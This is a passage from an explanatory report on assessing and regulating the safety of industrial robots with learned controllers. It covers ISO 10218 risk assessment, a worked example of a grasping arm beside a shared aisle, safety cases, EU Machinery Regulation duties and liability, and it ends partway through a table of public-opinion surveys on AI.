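3. Each risk gets an estimate based on the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether someone could avoid the harm.
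4. The assessor judges whether the risk is low enough.
5. If it isn't, the designers reduce it and the assessor returns to step 2, because a protective measure can create a new hazard.

The standard also sets the order of protective measures. Designers first try to remove the hazard, then add guards and safety functions, and use warnings and training only for the remaining risk. The steel post in the 1984 accident was itself a protective measure, which shows why the loop matters.

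ISO 10218 applies this method to industrial robots. Part 2 covers whole robot cells, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal. The contents list published by ISO (2025) places its clause on risk assessment directly after the definitions. A robot cell in this sense doesn't need a fence. Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* explains that light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions can also protect people, so an arm beside an open aisle can count as a cell.

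Validas' *ISO 10218* describes an annex of about 19 pages in the standard that recommends ways to check each protective measure, such as a practical test or a review of the circuit diagrams. The standard leaves software to the general standards for safety controls, so its checklist helps little in judging a neural network that chooses how to grasp an object.

### Who does the assessment

The robot manufacturer, the system integrator and the employer share the work of assessing a deployment. Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for system integrators, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. An integrator is the firm that combines an arm, a gripper, software and safety equipment into a working cell. The manufacturer knows how quickly the arm can brake, and the integrator knows what the arm will carry. The employer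 knows how people actually use the floor, including any shortcuts they take past the robot on the way to lunch.

The integrator has to pass on information about the cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives a robot maker's view, lists a handbook that covers the cell's intended use, range of motion, installation and recommended training. It adds that many companies buy the equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them.

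A learned controller makes the division less clear. The grasping model may come from a fourth company that has never seen the factory, and the employer may retrain it on pictures of its own parts. Retraining changes how the cell behaves, which is close to an integrator's work, but the employer may think of it as a routine software setting.

### One arm beside a shared aisle

The following example is invented, but its distances come from the earlier calculation of speed and separation monitoring. A robot arm uses a camera and a frozen model to pick aluminium housings from a bin and put them on a conveyor. One side of the cell is open to an aisle used by operators, cleaners and drivers.

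The assessor first defines the intended scope: 12 types of housing weighing up to 4 kg, one gripper with rounded fingers, a top speed of 1.0 metre per second, the lighting in that hall, and one numbered version of the model. Sharp parts, other grippers and online learning are out of scope.

The next step is to go through the tasks, because the hazards differ from one to another:

- In normal production, the arm can hit someone who steps out of the aisle, or drop a housing on their foot.
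- When someone changes the bin, the arm can trap a hand against its rim.
- Someone clearing a jam may release a part that was holding the gripper back.
- A cleaner may wipe the camera and shift it slightly, so that the next grasp misses.
- During a repair, a raised arm can sink when a technician releases its brake, and the gripper may still hold compressed air.
- During retraining, people stay close to an arm that is trying out new movements.

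The table follows one of these hazards from start to finish.

| Step | Entry for this hazard |
|---|---|
| Task and person | Normal production; a driver steps out of the aisle to fetch a dropped housing |
| Possible harm | The arm hits the driver or pins them against something fixed |
| Effect of the learned controller | The path and posture vary, so the blow can come from any direction within reach |
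| Severity | Serious; a broken bone or worse |
| Exposure | Frequent; about 40 people pass every hour |
| Chance of avoiding harm | Low; people can't learn the arm's path |
| Design measure | At least 0.5 m of free space between the arm's reach and any wall or post |
| Safety functions | A safety controller caps the speed at 1.0 m/s; a scanner triggers a protective stop at 1.19 m; the arm restarts only from a button outside the cell |
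| Required reliability | Level e, or level d if people can usually get out of the way |
| Check on site | Stopping time with a 4 kg part at full reach and top speed; scanner tests along the whole open side; a restart test with someone watching from outside |
| Remaining risk | A part can fly out of the gripper during a stop |
| Reasons for a new assessment | A heavier part, another gripper, a higher speed, a moved aisle, a new model version, an injury or near miss |

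A learned controller can change the reliability that a familiar method requires. ISO 13849-1, the standard behind the performance levels, includes a chart for choosing the required level. If the harm is serious and exposure is frequent, the chart gives level d when people can avoid the harm and level e when they hardly can. Workers beside a programmed arm learn its path and can often step back in time. They can't do so as easily if the arm takes a new path for every part, so the same cell can move from level d to level e even if the arm's speed and weight stay the same.

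Laser scanners generally reach level d at most. The integrator would therefore have to close off the open side or slow the arm whenever someone is nearby, to give people time to step back. If a robot standard sets a level for a particular safety function, that level takes precedence over the chart.

Tests on site can also lead to design changes. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop instead of the assumed 0.3, the separation distance rises from 1.19 to 1.40 metres and the scanner has to cover a larger area. The integrator must measure the stopping time in the posture where the arm takes longest to stop.

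The protective stop can also create a hazard. When the arm stops from 1.0 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, it decelerates at 3.3 m/s², so the gripper has to hold back a 4 kg part with about 13 newtons. If the model has chosen a weak grip, the part could slide out at a height of 1.2 metres. It would then hit a driver who kept walking towards the arm about 0.36 seconds later, at roughly knee height, even though the arm stopped short of them as planned.

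A conventional check can prevent this. While still above the bin, the arm jerks each part harder than an emergency stop would and uses a force sensor to confirm that the grip holds. The assessor then doesn't need to know how the model chooses its grips.

### Where the method comes under strain

Learned controllers make step 2 the weak point of the loop. An engineer can list a programmed arm's movements and check each for hazards, but cannot list all of a learned controller's movements because they depend on what its camera records. *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment*, from the British engineering institution IET, describes an emerging alternative in which engineers judge AI performance statistically, using representative data and stated confidence levels. It raises the question of how this fits with ISO 10218-1, which relies on robots behaving predictably.

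Statistical testing works well for frequent mistakes. If the arm picks 3,000 parts without dropping one, the drop rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At 200 parts an hour, this test takes 15 hours. But a cell that runs for 4,000 hours a year picks 800,000 parts, so at that rate it could still drop up to about 800 a year, or one every five hours of operation. After each drop, someone may step into the cell to pick the part up. The grasping success rate belongs in the risk assessment because it partly determines how often people are exposed to the cell's hazards.

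A 15-hour trial will almost certainly contain no rare and serious mistakes, so the assessor can account for them by assuming the worst, that the arm may be anywhere within its reach, moving at the highest permitted speed and carrying the heaviest permitted part. This requires more floor space because the protected area has to surround the arm's whole reach, even if the arm rarely uses half of it.

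The worst case also has to include what the arm might pick up. If someone leaves a box cutter in the bin, the model may treat it as another object to grasp, and the arm could then carry a blade past the aisle without exceeding any speed or force limit. With a scale in the gripper, the system could reject anything lighter than the lightest housing. To think of this check, the assessor has to ask what else could end up in the bin, which hardly matters for a programmed arm with a fixed pick position.

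Regulators have begun to say what evidence they want. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, about robots that inspect railways, nuclear sites and similar places. The participants wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, an explicit list of assumptions, and evidence for fallback modes as well as normal operation. They also saw difficulties in giving a robot a task beyond its original safety limits.

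For the arm, an integrator could test whether the scanner and speed limit work independently of the grasping model by crashing the computer that runs the model while the arm is moving, then by making that computer command twice the permitted speed. Both safeguards should work in each test. The workshop's findings are not official requirements, and the report keeps the answers anonymous, so a manufacturer can't tell which regulator would insist on which test.

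Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, propose several extensions to conventional safety assurance, but expect them only to "go some way" towards reducing the gap with conventional systems.

### Safety cases and the BIG framework

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal. This approach suits machines for which no standard lists all the right tests. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

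*Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, May 2026) recommends one form of this argument, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) framework, to industry. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, an integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical sides, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice. The briefing uses autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots as examples.

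*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the structure in detail. The top layer is an ethical argument about who gains from a system and who bears its risks. In the aisle example, a contract cleaner bears some of the risk but gains nothing from the faster output, which the framework is meant to rule out. The layer below deals with the whole system, and the lowest layer deals with the AI model. A model built for one purpose and a general-purpose model need different arguments.

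The system layer must include evidence that the machine is safe both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for. For a driverless vehicle that carries parts through a factory, those conditions are a dry floor and even lighting, and the evidence comes from braking tests and scanner coverage. But someone may spill oil, or open a loading door so that low sun shines into the camera, so the safety case also needs evidence that the vehicle slows down or stops even though it may not recognise what has changed. On an oily floor, the vehicle must already be going slowly enough to stop, so the safety case may have to rely on a lower speed limit rather than better recognition.

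For a single-purpose model, the framework uses the six-stage method Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each stage is illustrated here with invented questions about the grasping arm.

| Stage | A question about the grasping model |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which hazards can a bad grasp contribute to? |
| Safety requirements | How many dropped parts per 1,000 are acceptable, and in what lighting? |
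| Data management | Do the training images include oily parts and nearly empty bins? |
| Model learning | Does training penalise a weak grip as well as a failed one? |
| Model verification | Does the model meet the requirements on images kept out of training? |
| Model deployment | Does it still meet them on the real arm, and what happens if it doesn't? |

The method's main contribution is to link each hazard to something an engineer can change. Habli and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden large changes in the dose can harm patients, and the model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. The researchers added a penalty for these changes to the training objective, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it. The share fell to 8%, still more than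 twice the doctors' rate.

Researchers gradually added haze to test images for several image classifiers and found that the most accurate model on clear images was not the most accurate in thick haze. A factory that tests grasping models on images from a clean lens may therefore choose the wrong one for a dusty hall. The integrator could repeat the comparison with images taken at the end of a dusty shift.

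The framework also requires reasons to trust the evidence. For instance, a claim that the cell is safe against every listed hazard gives little assurance if the list is incomplete, so the assessors must explain in a separate argument how they compiled and reviewed it. This requirement makes the difficulty with learned controllers explicit but doesn't resolve it.

Safety cases can turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues recall that the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted this danger. They also acknowledge critics who see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Companies and regulators adopt them largely because they seem sensible. The paper's examples come mostly from medicine, aviation and satellites, and Habli and colleagues call urgently for case studies of actual AI systems. A BIG safety case is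 therefore a good way for a factory manager to find missing evidence, but completing one doesn't show that the cell will injure fewer people.

### How ready are general-purpose robot models?

An integrator who wants to use a ready-made model can consult *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey that rates 324 models that can handle objects. A robotic foundation model is a broadly trained model that engineers can adapt to many tasks or robots, and vision-language-action models are one type. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells factory automation.

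Researchers derived 149 criteria from the needs of industry, including safety, response time, perception and the cost of fitting a model into a plant. They then decided whether each model met each criterion, making 48,276 decisions in total. Language models helped make these decisions under conservative rules, and the researchers checked the procedure against expert judgements.

Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Most did well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest, so a model that responds quickly might do little to support safe operation. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on building safety, speed and reliable perception into systems that outsiders can audit than on further benchmark successes.

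The survey rated 324 models from what their developers had published, without running them all on a robot. A model can lose points because its paper doesn't mention a feature it has, or gain points for a claim that wouldn't hold true in a factory. Some criteria, such as cost, also have little to do with injuries. An assessor therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is from its score, but the criteria are useful as questions for a supplier.

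The survey also ranks ways of controlling robots on a five-step scale from fixed programs to generalist systems, and it treats online adaptation as part of the move to the top step. Developers thus count online adaptation as progress, even though it makes an assessment go out of date. DeepSync's *AI in Robotics* (2026), a European policy brief, states that AI systems in critical contexts may not learn online and that no consolidated methods exist to test those that do.

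### Retraining and remote updates

After start-up, the employer needs to know which parts of the assessment a change affects. Repeating all of it for every new part would be so expensive that people would stop reporting changes. For the arm beside the aisle, a sensible division might look like this:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version with the same limits | Grasps and paths on recorded scenes, the drop rate, the number of protective stops |
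| Heavier part or different gripper | Stopping time, separation distance, grip strength, injuries the new tool could cause |
| Moved or widened aisle | Scanner coverage, number of passers-by, places where someone could be trapped |
| New camera | Calibration and grasping in the hall's real lighting |
| Online learning switched on | Every result that assumed a fixed version |

The last change leaves standing only those results that hold for any version, such as the stopping distance at a capped speed.

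With remote updates, a supplier can send the same mistake to every robot in a fleet overnight. If a new version has a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of operation, a single robot working 4,000 hours a year would show it after two and a half years on average, while a fleet of 500 would show it about every 20 operating hours.

Suppliers can release an update to a few robots first, but this mainly catches frequent faults. If five robots get the new version, a fault that occurs once in 50 hours of robot operation will appear after about 10 hours on average. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would take about 2,000, and few suppliers will wait that long. The employer therefore still needs limits that no update can change and a quick way to return to the previous version. ENEOS kept the ability to switch back quickly at its distillation column.

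An employer can also insist on choosing when an update starts. If an update starts in the middle of a night shift, the fewest people who could recognise odd behaviour are on site, and a technician may be inside the cell.

### Drift and near misses

Monitoring can reveal when new conditions, such as shinier castings, make a frozen model worse, but it needs a way to check the model's outputs independently. Habli and colleagues point out that an image classifier is hard to assess while it is running, because nothing supplies the correct answer. Grasping is easier to monitor, since a force sensor detects whether the part is still in the gripper.

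Suppose the arm normally drops 1 part in 1,000 and handles 200 parts an hour for 16 hours a day, so it drops about 3.2 parts a day. If the drops are independent, an alarm set at eight drops a day would give a false alarm about once in 60 working days. If the drop rate doubled, the alarm would go off after about three days on average. Setting it at six drops would detect the change sooner but cause a false alarm roughly every ten days, and staff might begin to ignore it.

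DNV (2026), a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls monitoring for drift essential but insufficient where failures have serious consequences. For example, the arm could keep dropping the same number of parts while moving closer to the aisle. Records of its paths and protective stops can reveal this, but the employer has to compare the stops with the number of people passing, since a busier aisle also causes more stops.

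Near-miss reports cover what the sensors don't record, such as a driver who jumped back before reaching the scanner's field. Each report needs the time and the model version so that someone can match it with the robot's log. Workers also need to feel safe from blame when they report. Some injured workers in Ohio did not claim compensation because they feared retaliation, and workers have even less reason to report a near miss.

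Injury records don't include whether a robot's risk assessment was up to date, so they can't show how often employers reassess robots after a change. An inspector can find out more at a single site by comparing the dates of the latest software release and the risk assessment.

### Repair, cleaning and retraining on site

Workers repairing a robot need protection that doesn't depend on software. The usual procedure is to switch off the electricity and compressed air, lock both supplies with a personal padlock, release any stored pressure, support the raised arm, and then try to start the machine to confirm that it stays off. A learned controller, a scheduling agent or a remote update can't restore power while the main switch is padlocked. Since most of the US robot deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance, this procedure probably deserves more attention than the grasping model.

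If locking out the arm takes ten minutes and picking up a dropped housing takes ten seconds, workers will look for ways to skip the lockout, and with a drop every five hours they will often have the chance. A chute that carries dropped parts out of the cell would improve safety more than another warning sign.

Repairs can also change how a model behaves even when its software stays the same. If a technician refits a camera 1.5 metres above the bin and leaves it 2 degrees off its original angle, the arm will aim about 5 centimetres to one side. The arm therefore needs a calibration check before it returns to normal speed after any work on the camera, even cleaning the lens.

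Retraining on site is harder to protect because the arm needs power. In AgiBot's fleet experiment, operators reset the scene after each attempt. If an employer retrained the arm with 500 attempts and someone reached in after each one, people would enter the cell as often as they would for dropped parts in 2,500 hours of production. The assessment should therefore treat retraining as a separate task with its own protective measures. The employer could use a tipping mechanism to reset the bin from outside the cell. When someone has to stand inside the cell, the usual protection is a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and a hand-held switch that stops the arm if the person lets go or squeezes hard.

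### Workers who expect yesterday's behaviour

People who work beside a machine usually learn where they can safely stand from experience rather than from the manual. A driver who knows that the arm always swings left after a pick may walk past on the right. If a new version swings right for some parts, that habit makes the driver less safe than a newcomer who keeps well away.

An employer can reduce the problem by treating a new version like a new machine. Before the shift, a supervisor tells people what has changed and shows them the arm at low speed. A sign on the cell shows the version and the date. The arm runs slowly for the first day, and neighbouring arms get the same version at the same time so that workers don't have to remember how two versions behave. Agency workers and cleaners need the same briefing but are the easiest to leave out, because they may not be there on the day of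 the change.

Briefings don't work if the model changes every few minutes, as the policies in the fleet-learning experiments did. Nobody can explain each version to the people nearby, and the supplier may not know what has changed. Only the arm's limits are stable enough to teach: where it can reach, how fast it can move, and where it will stop for a person. Workers can rely on those limits only if the learning software cannot change them.

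## What does the law require of machines that learn?

The EU's safety rules for machines that learn apply from 20 January 2027. A maker will have to keep such a machine within a defined task and space, consider before the sale how its behaviour may change, and make it record changes to its software. An outside body must assess a learned system only if the system performs a safety function. A learned controller that only moves the machine can usually go on sale once the maker declares that it meets the rules. It is still unclear whether the strictest rules cover frozen models, which no longer learn. Further duties will apply from August 2028.

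### Duties under the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines sold or first used in the EU, including those that a factory builds for its own use. Importers must check that a foreign maker has carried out the required assessment. The new duties largely do not apply to machines already on the market before 20 January 2027, unless someone later modifies them substantially. Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt, but a robot that learns on a production line would hardly qualify.

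The table lists the requirements that matter most for learned controllers, with invented examples.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment covers hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve | Before selling an arm that will learn new grips, the maker considers which of them could let a part fly out |
| The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space" | An arm that picks parts from a bin can't learn to reach across the aisle |
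| People can correct the machine at all times | An engineer can restore an earlier version |
| Where relevant, the machine communicates its planned actions to operators | A light shows which way the arm will swing |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even during learning | Training can't raise the speed limit on which the scanner's distance depends |
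| The machine records changes to its software | An investigator can see that a new version arrived the night before an accident |

The last two requirements apply to every machine. The others are aimed at machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

A defined task and movement space is close to an intended scope, but it doesn't cover speeds, materials or people. The robot that learned to carry parts past the aisle would stay within its task and space if the maker had included that route, however often it triggered protective stops. A maker can make the rule more useful by defining the space narrowly, for example by excluding the strip beside the aisle.

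The Machinery Regulation also requires a machine to keep a record of the versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for one year. These records are only for demonstrating compliance to an authority that asks for them. The requirement to record decisions doesn't cover a learned controller without a safety function, so after an injury there may be no record of what the camera detected before the arm moved.

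Makers have some leeway. Where the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet an objective fully, the maker must design it to come as close as possible. With learned systems, a maker and an authority could easily disagree about how close is possible.

An AI agent that schedules maintenance is usually not machinery, but the law still applies to it indirectly, because connecting a remote device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. So if an agent's restart command could start a conveyor while a fitter is inside, the conveyor's maker may have a compliance problem, even if another company supplied the agent.

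### When does an outside body have to assess a machine?

Most makers assess their own machines, declare that the machines meet the requirements and attach the CE mark. For a short list of riskier products, they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has approved to assess products independently. Industrial robots as such are not on the list.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must always assess systems that perform a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. This applies both to safety components sold separately and to safety systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system and leaves the rest of the machine to the maker.

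The grasping model in the arm beside the shared aisle has no safety function, because a scanner and a conventional safety controller protect people. The maker can therefore assess the arm and put it on sale without outside review, even if the model keeps learning. The maker still has to carry out a risk assessment and compile a technical file.

This division makes sense if the conventional guard works whatever the model does, because an outside assessor's time is then better spent on the scanner. But the guard depends on the arm's longest stopping time and heaviest load, and the maker could get these wrong without any outsider noticing until an accident or an inspection.

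The technical file may also be less useful to inspectors for a machine that learns than for a programmed one. Inspectors can ask for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but the regulation defines source code as something "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which doesn't describe the parameters of a neural network.

### Does "self-evolving behaviour" include frozen models?

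The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only systems that can keep learning after the sale, or broadly, to include frozen models, which no longer learn but whose behaviour came from training. Most learned controllers in factories are probably frozen, so the special rules would apply to many products under the broad reading and to hardly any under the narrow one.

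The wording favours the narrow reading, which excludes frozen models. A frozen model doesn't evolve, and if engineers replace it with a new version, it hasn't evolved by itself. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describe machines that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from compulsory outside assessment, and a frozen model in use can do neither.

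However, recital 55 also describes the excluded software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Supporters of the broad reading can reply that nobody programmed a neural network's responses in this sense, so a frozen network meets only half of the description.

Their better argument rests on the rule's purpose. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment on the grounds that these systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. A frozen detector also depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. Freezing it doesn't help it detect a person crouching in grey overalls if its training data included no such example.

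The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty. Few companies are likely to sell a safety function that changes in use, because the changes would keep invalidating its tests. It would be odd for legislators to devote two entries in a short list of dangerous products to something that barely exists, though they may have been preparing for future products.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad reading. It says the law takes a "capability-based approach", under which even a reinforcement-learning algorithm frozen after training counts as self-evolving. It refers to unnamed expert interpretations and doesn't address recital 55. Intertek sells assessments of machines and AI systems, so it would gain work if this reading prevailed. No independent body seems to have publicly endorsed the broad reading.

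The dispute matters less for detectors sold as separate products, because the Machinery Regulation puts protective devices that detect people on a second list, whether or not they use learning. Makers of these devices can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (officially recognised European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards for AI are available yet under the regulation. A frozen AI camera sold as a safety device will therefore probably need a notified body under either reading.

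| Learned system | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Controller without a safety function, on a machine that isn't listed | Maker assesses it | Maker assesses it |
| Frozen person detector sold separately | Notified body, until suitable standards exist | Notified body |
| Frozen person detector built into the maker's own robot | Probably the maker alone | Notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body |

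The readings lead to different results in the third row. That row is inferred from the wording of the lists, since the entry for built-in systems mentions only those with self-evolving behaviour. A robot maker could then sell a robot with its own frozen detector after doing its own assessment, while a sensor company selling the same detector separately would need a notified body. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, which is a good practical reason to prefer the broad reading.

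Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty but can't end it. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the guide to the new regulation will be non-binding and will prioritize AI and cybersecurity. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an online article by a seller of compliance software, reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. None covers AI safety functions. The editors had not fully approved the draft on that subject in October, and the explanations on autonomous mobile machines were also unfinished.

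A maker planning to sell a robot with a frozen detector in early 2027 must therefore choose a reading without official help. Asking a notified body is legally safer but takes time and money. If the maker relies on the narrow reading and a court later rejects it, the robot will have been on the market without the required assessment.

### Why did the EU move AI duties into machinery law?

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety function was due to come under two EU laws. The Machinery Regulation would apply to the machine, and the AI Act, the general law on AI, would add duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties cover areas such as training data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

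*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July. It removes machinery from most of the AI Act's direct duties. Instead, the European Commission must add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

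The main argument for the change is that it spares makers duplicate work. EUROGIP gives the example of a safety component that might otherwise have needed one assessment under the AI Act and another as part of the complete machine. A single set of rules also lets the Commission adapt the requirements to machines, where the main danger is physical injury rather than, for example, an unfair loan decision.

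The saving may be smaller than it sounds. The AI Act already allowed companies to assess AI risks within their existing risk and quality management, as the Digital Omnibus acknowledges. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) concludes from talks with industry that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk test, so few are affected for now.

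That test has two parts. The AI has to be a safety component, and the product has to be on one of the lists for outside assessment, even if following a standard would let the maker assess it alone. A learned controller on an ordinary robot arm fails the second part, so the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to it anyway.

The law is less clear about a learned controller for a metal press that workers load by hand, a type of machine on the second list. The Digital Omnibus states that AI used solely for automation or performance has no safety function, and the British department treats AI used only for automation as outside the high-risk group. But the Omnibus's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A controller that closes the press at the wrong moment endangers workers, so under that definition it could still be in the high-risk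 group.

The argument against the change is that it leaves a gap between 20 January 2027 and 2 August 2028, when a maker of a learned safety monitor has to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the AI Act's requirements on training data. Neuromeka's monitor, whose training data contained no real people, shows why those requirements matter. A careful notified body might notice such a defect anyway, because the maker still has to show that the safety function works.

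Moving machinery out of the AI Act created only part of the gap. The same law postponed the Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 as well. All parts of the Act had been due to apply by August 2027, so the postponement delays protection by up to a year.

The bigger risk is that the Commission misses its deadline. The AI Act's duties will start automatically on 2 August 2028 for other products, but for machines nothing starts until the Commission has adopted its rules and the European Parliament and the member states have had two months to object, a period they can extend by another two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the beginning of April 2028. EUROGIP points out that the effect of the change depends on what these rules contain.

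Workers may face a more lasting loss of protection. Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing it. This article no longer applies directly to machinery, and it isn't among those the Commission has to carry over, which cover requirements for systems and their makers. EU countries can fill the gap, because the Machinery Regulation allows them to set their own rules for protecting workers who use machines, but protection may then differ between countries.

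The articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents are on the list. If the Commission carries them over in full, makers of high-risk systems will have to report serious accidents involving their AI. These reports would improve on injury records, which rarely identify a machine's control method. The requirement still wouldn't cover ordinary learned controllers, because they aren't high-risk.

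### Rules in the United Kingdom, the United States and China

The United Kingdom has two sets of rules. The EU's Machinery Regulation, including the 2026 changes, applies in Northern Ireland. Great Britain keeps its 2008 Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations, which predate modern machine learning, but still accepts machines with the EU's CE mark. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says the government intends to update the British rules in line with the Machinery Regulation and is considering what to require for AI. Most British suppliers will probably follow the EU rules anyway because they sell in the EU.

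The United States puts the main duty on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA also enforces specific rules on machine guards and locking out power during maintenance, but it has traditionally regulated robots without a standard written for them. The US edition of ISO 10218 is voluntary, though inspectors can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard.

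A US factory can therefore install a learned controller without any government body approving it first. The general duty can cover hazards that nobody had in mind when Congress passed the law in 1970. But it covers only "recognised" hazards, so an employer could argue that nobody in the industry yet recognised a particular learned behaviour as dangerous. An EU maker, by contrast, has to look for foreseeable hazards before the sale.

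China's Work Safety Law also places broad duties on employers. A company that introduces new technology or equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train its workers. China has also adopted national robot-safety standards based on ISO 10218. A Chinese maker that exports to the EU must meet the Machinery Regulation too, so the same model of robot could need an outside assessment for a factory in Germany but no comparable one for a factory in Shanghai.

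### Who is liable when an update causes an injury?

The legal requirements for a machine that learns depend mainly on who changed the machine and whether the manufacturer had planned for the change. The Machinery Regulation determines who must ensure that a changed machine complies with the law. Other laws cover compensation for injured workers.

A person who makes a "substantial modification" takes over the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine or part. A change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

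- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A software update can meet these conditions, but a large change in behaviour alone does not. Suppose the employer with the arm beside the aisle retrains the grasping model on its own parts. The arm then takes new paths and drops more housings, but the existing scanner and speed limit still protect people. If no new protective device is needed, the employer has probably not made a substantial modification.

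If the employer also doubles the arm's top speed to 2.0 metres per second, which the manufacturer had not planned for, the required distance rises from 1.19 to 2.22 metres. If the employer has to add a second scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the change is probably substantial, and the employer becomes the manufacturer in law. If new settings let the existing scanner cover the larger area, the answer is less clear, even though the arm is equally fast in both cases.

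The manufacturer remains responsible for updates it planned. Its original risk assessment has to address future software versions it foresees at the time of sale, as the European Union explains in recital 32. The same should hold for online learning that the manufacturer designed into the machine, since it had to assess the machine's intended evolution in advance. A manufacturer could not easily blame the robot's own learning for an injury. It would have a better defence if the employer had switched on a learning function that the instructions ruled out.

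Compensation in the EU will increasingly depend on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer liable for a defect caused by an update under its control. Courts judging whether a product was defective can consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. An injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

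Proving the defect may be the hardest part of an injured worker's claim. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation are meant for authorities, so the worker has no direct right to them under that law. The Product Liability Directive allows a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but this helps only if the data still exist. If a worker sues 14 months after an accident, the manufacturer may already have lawfully deleted the safety system's decision data.

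An employer can be responsible for a worker's injury if it ignored the instructions, skipped a new risk assessment or failed to tell workers about a new version of the robot's model. In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays regardless of fault and in return bars most lawsuits against the employer. The worker can still sue the robot's manufacturer or the company that supplied the update. When several companies have changed the same model, they are likely to dispute which version caused the injury, so an employer has a financial reason to keep its own record of every version and who installed it.

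## How do factory risks compare with public fears of autonomous AI?

Large majorities in recent surveys expect AI to eliminate jobs and weaken privacy. Factory AI mainly endangers the few people who work near a machine. A robot arm and a powerful AI system beyond human control could both cause harm through a badly chosen objective, but the arm has a fixed reach and usually a separate emergency stop. The risks become more similar when an AI agent can change several plant systems at once.

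### What the public fears

Many of the newest surveys are American. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects on separate areas of life (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (BetaNews, 2025) covers a Gallup question about whether AI is a threat in itself. For other countries, the main sources are the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) and the international figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

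| Survey | People | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| McClain and Park | The same people | What will AI do to the number of US jobs over 20 years? | 71% fewer jobs, 5% more |
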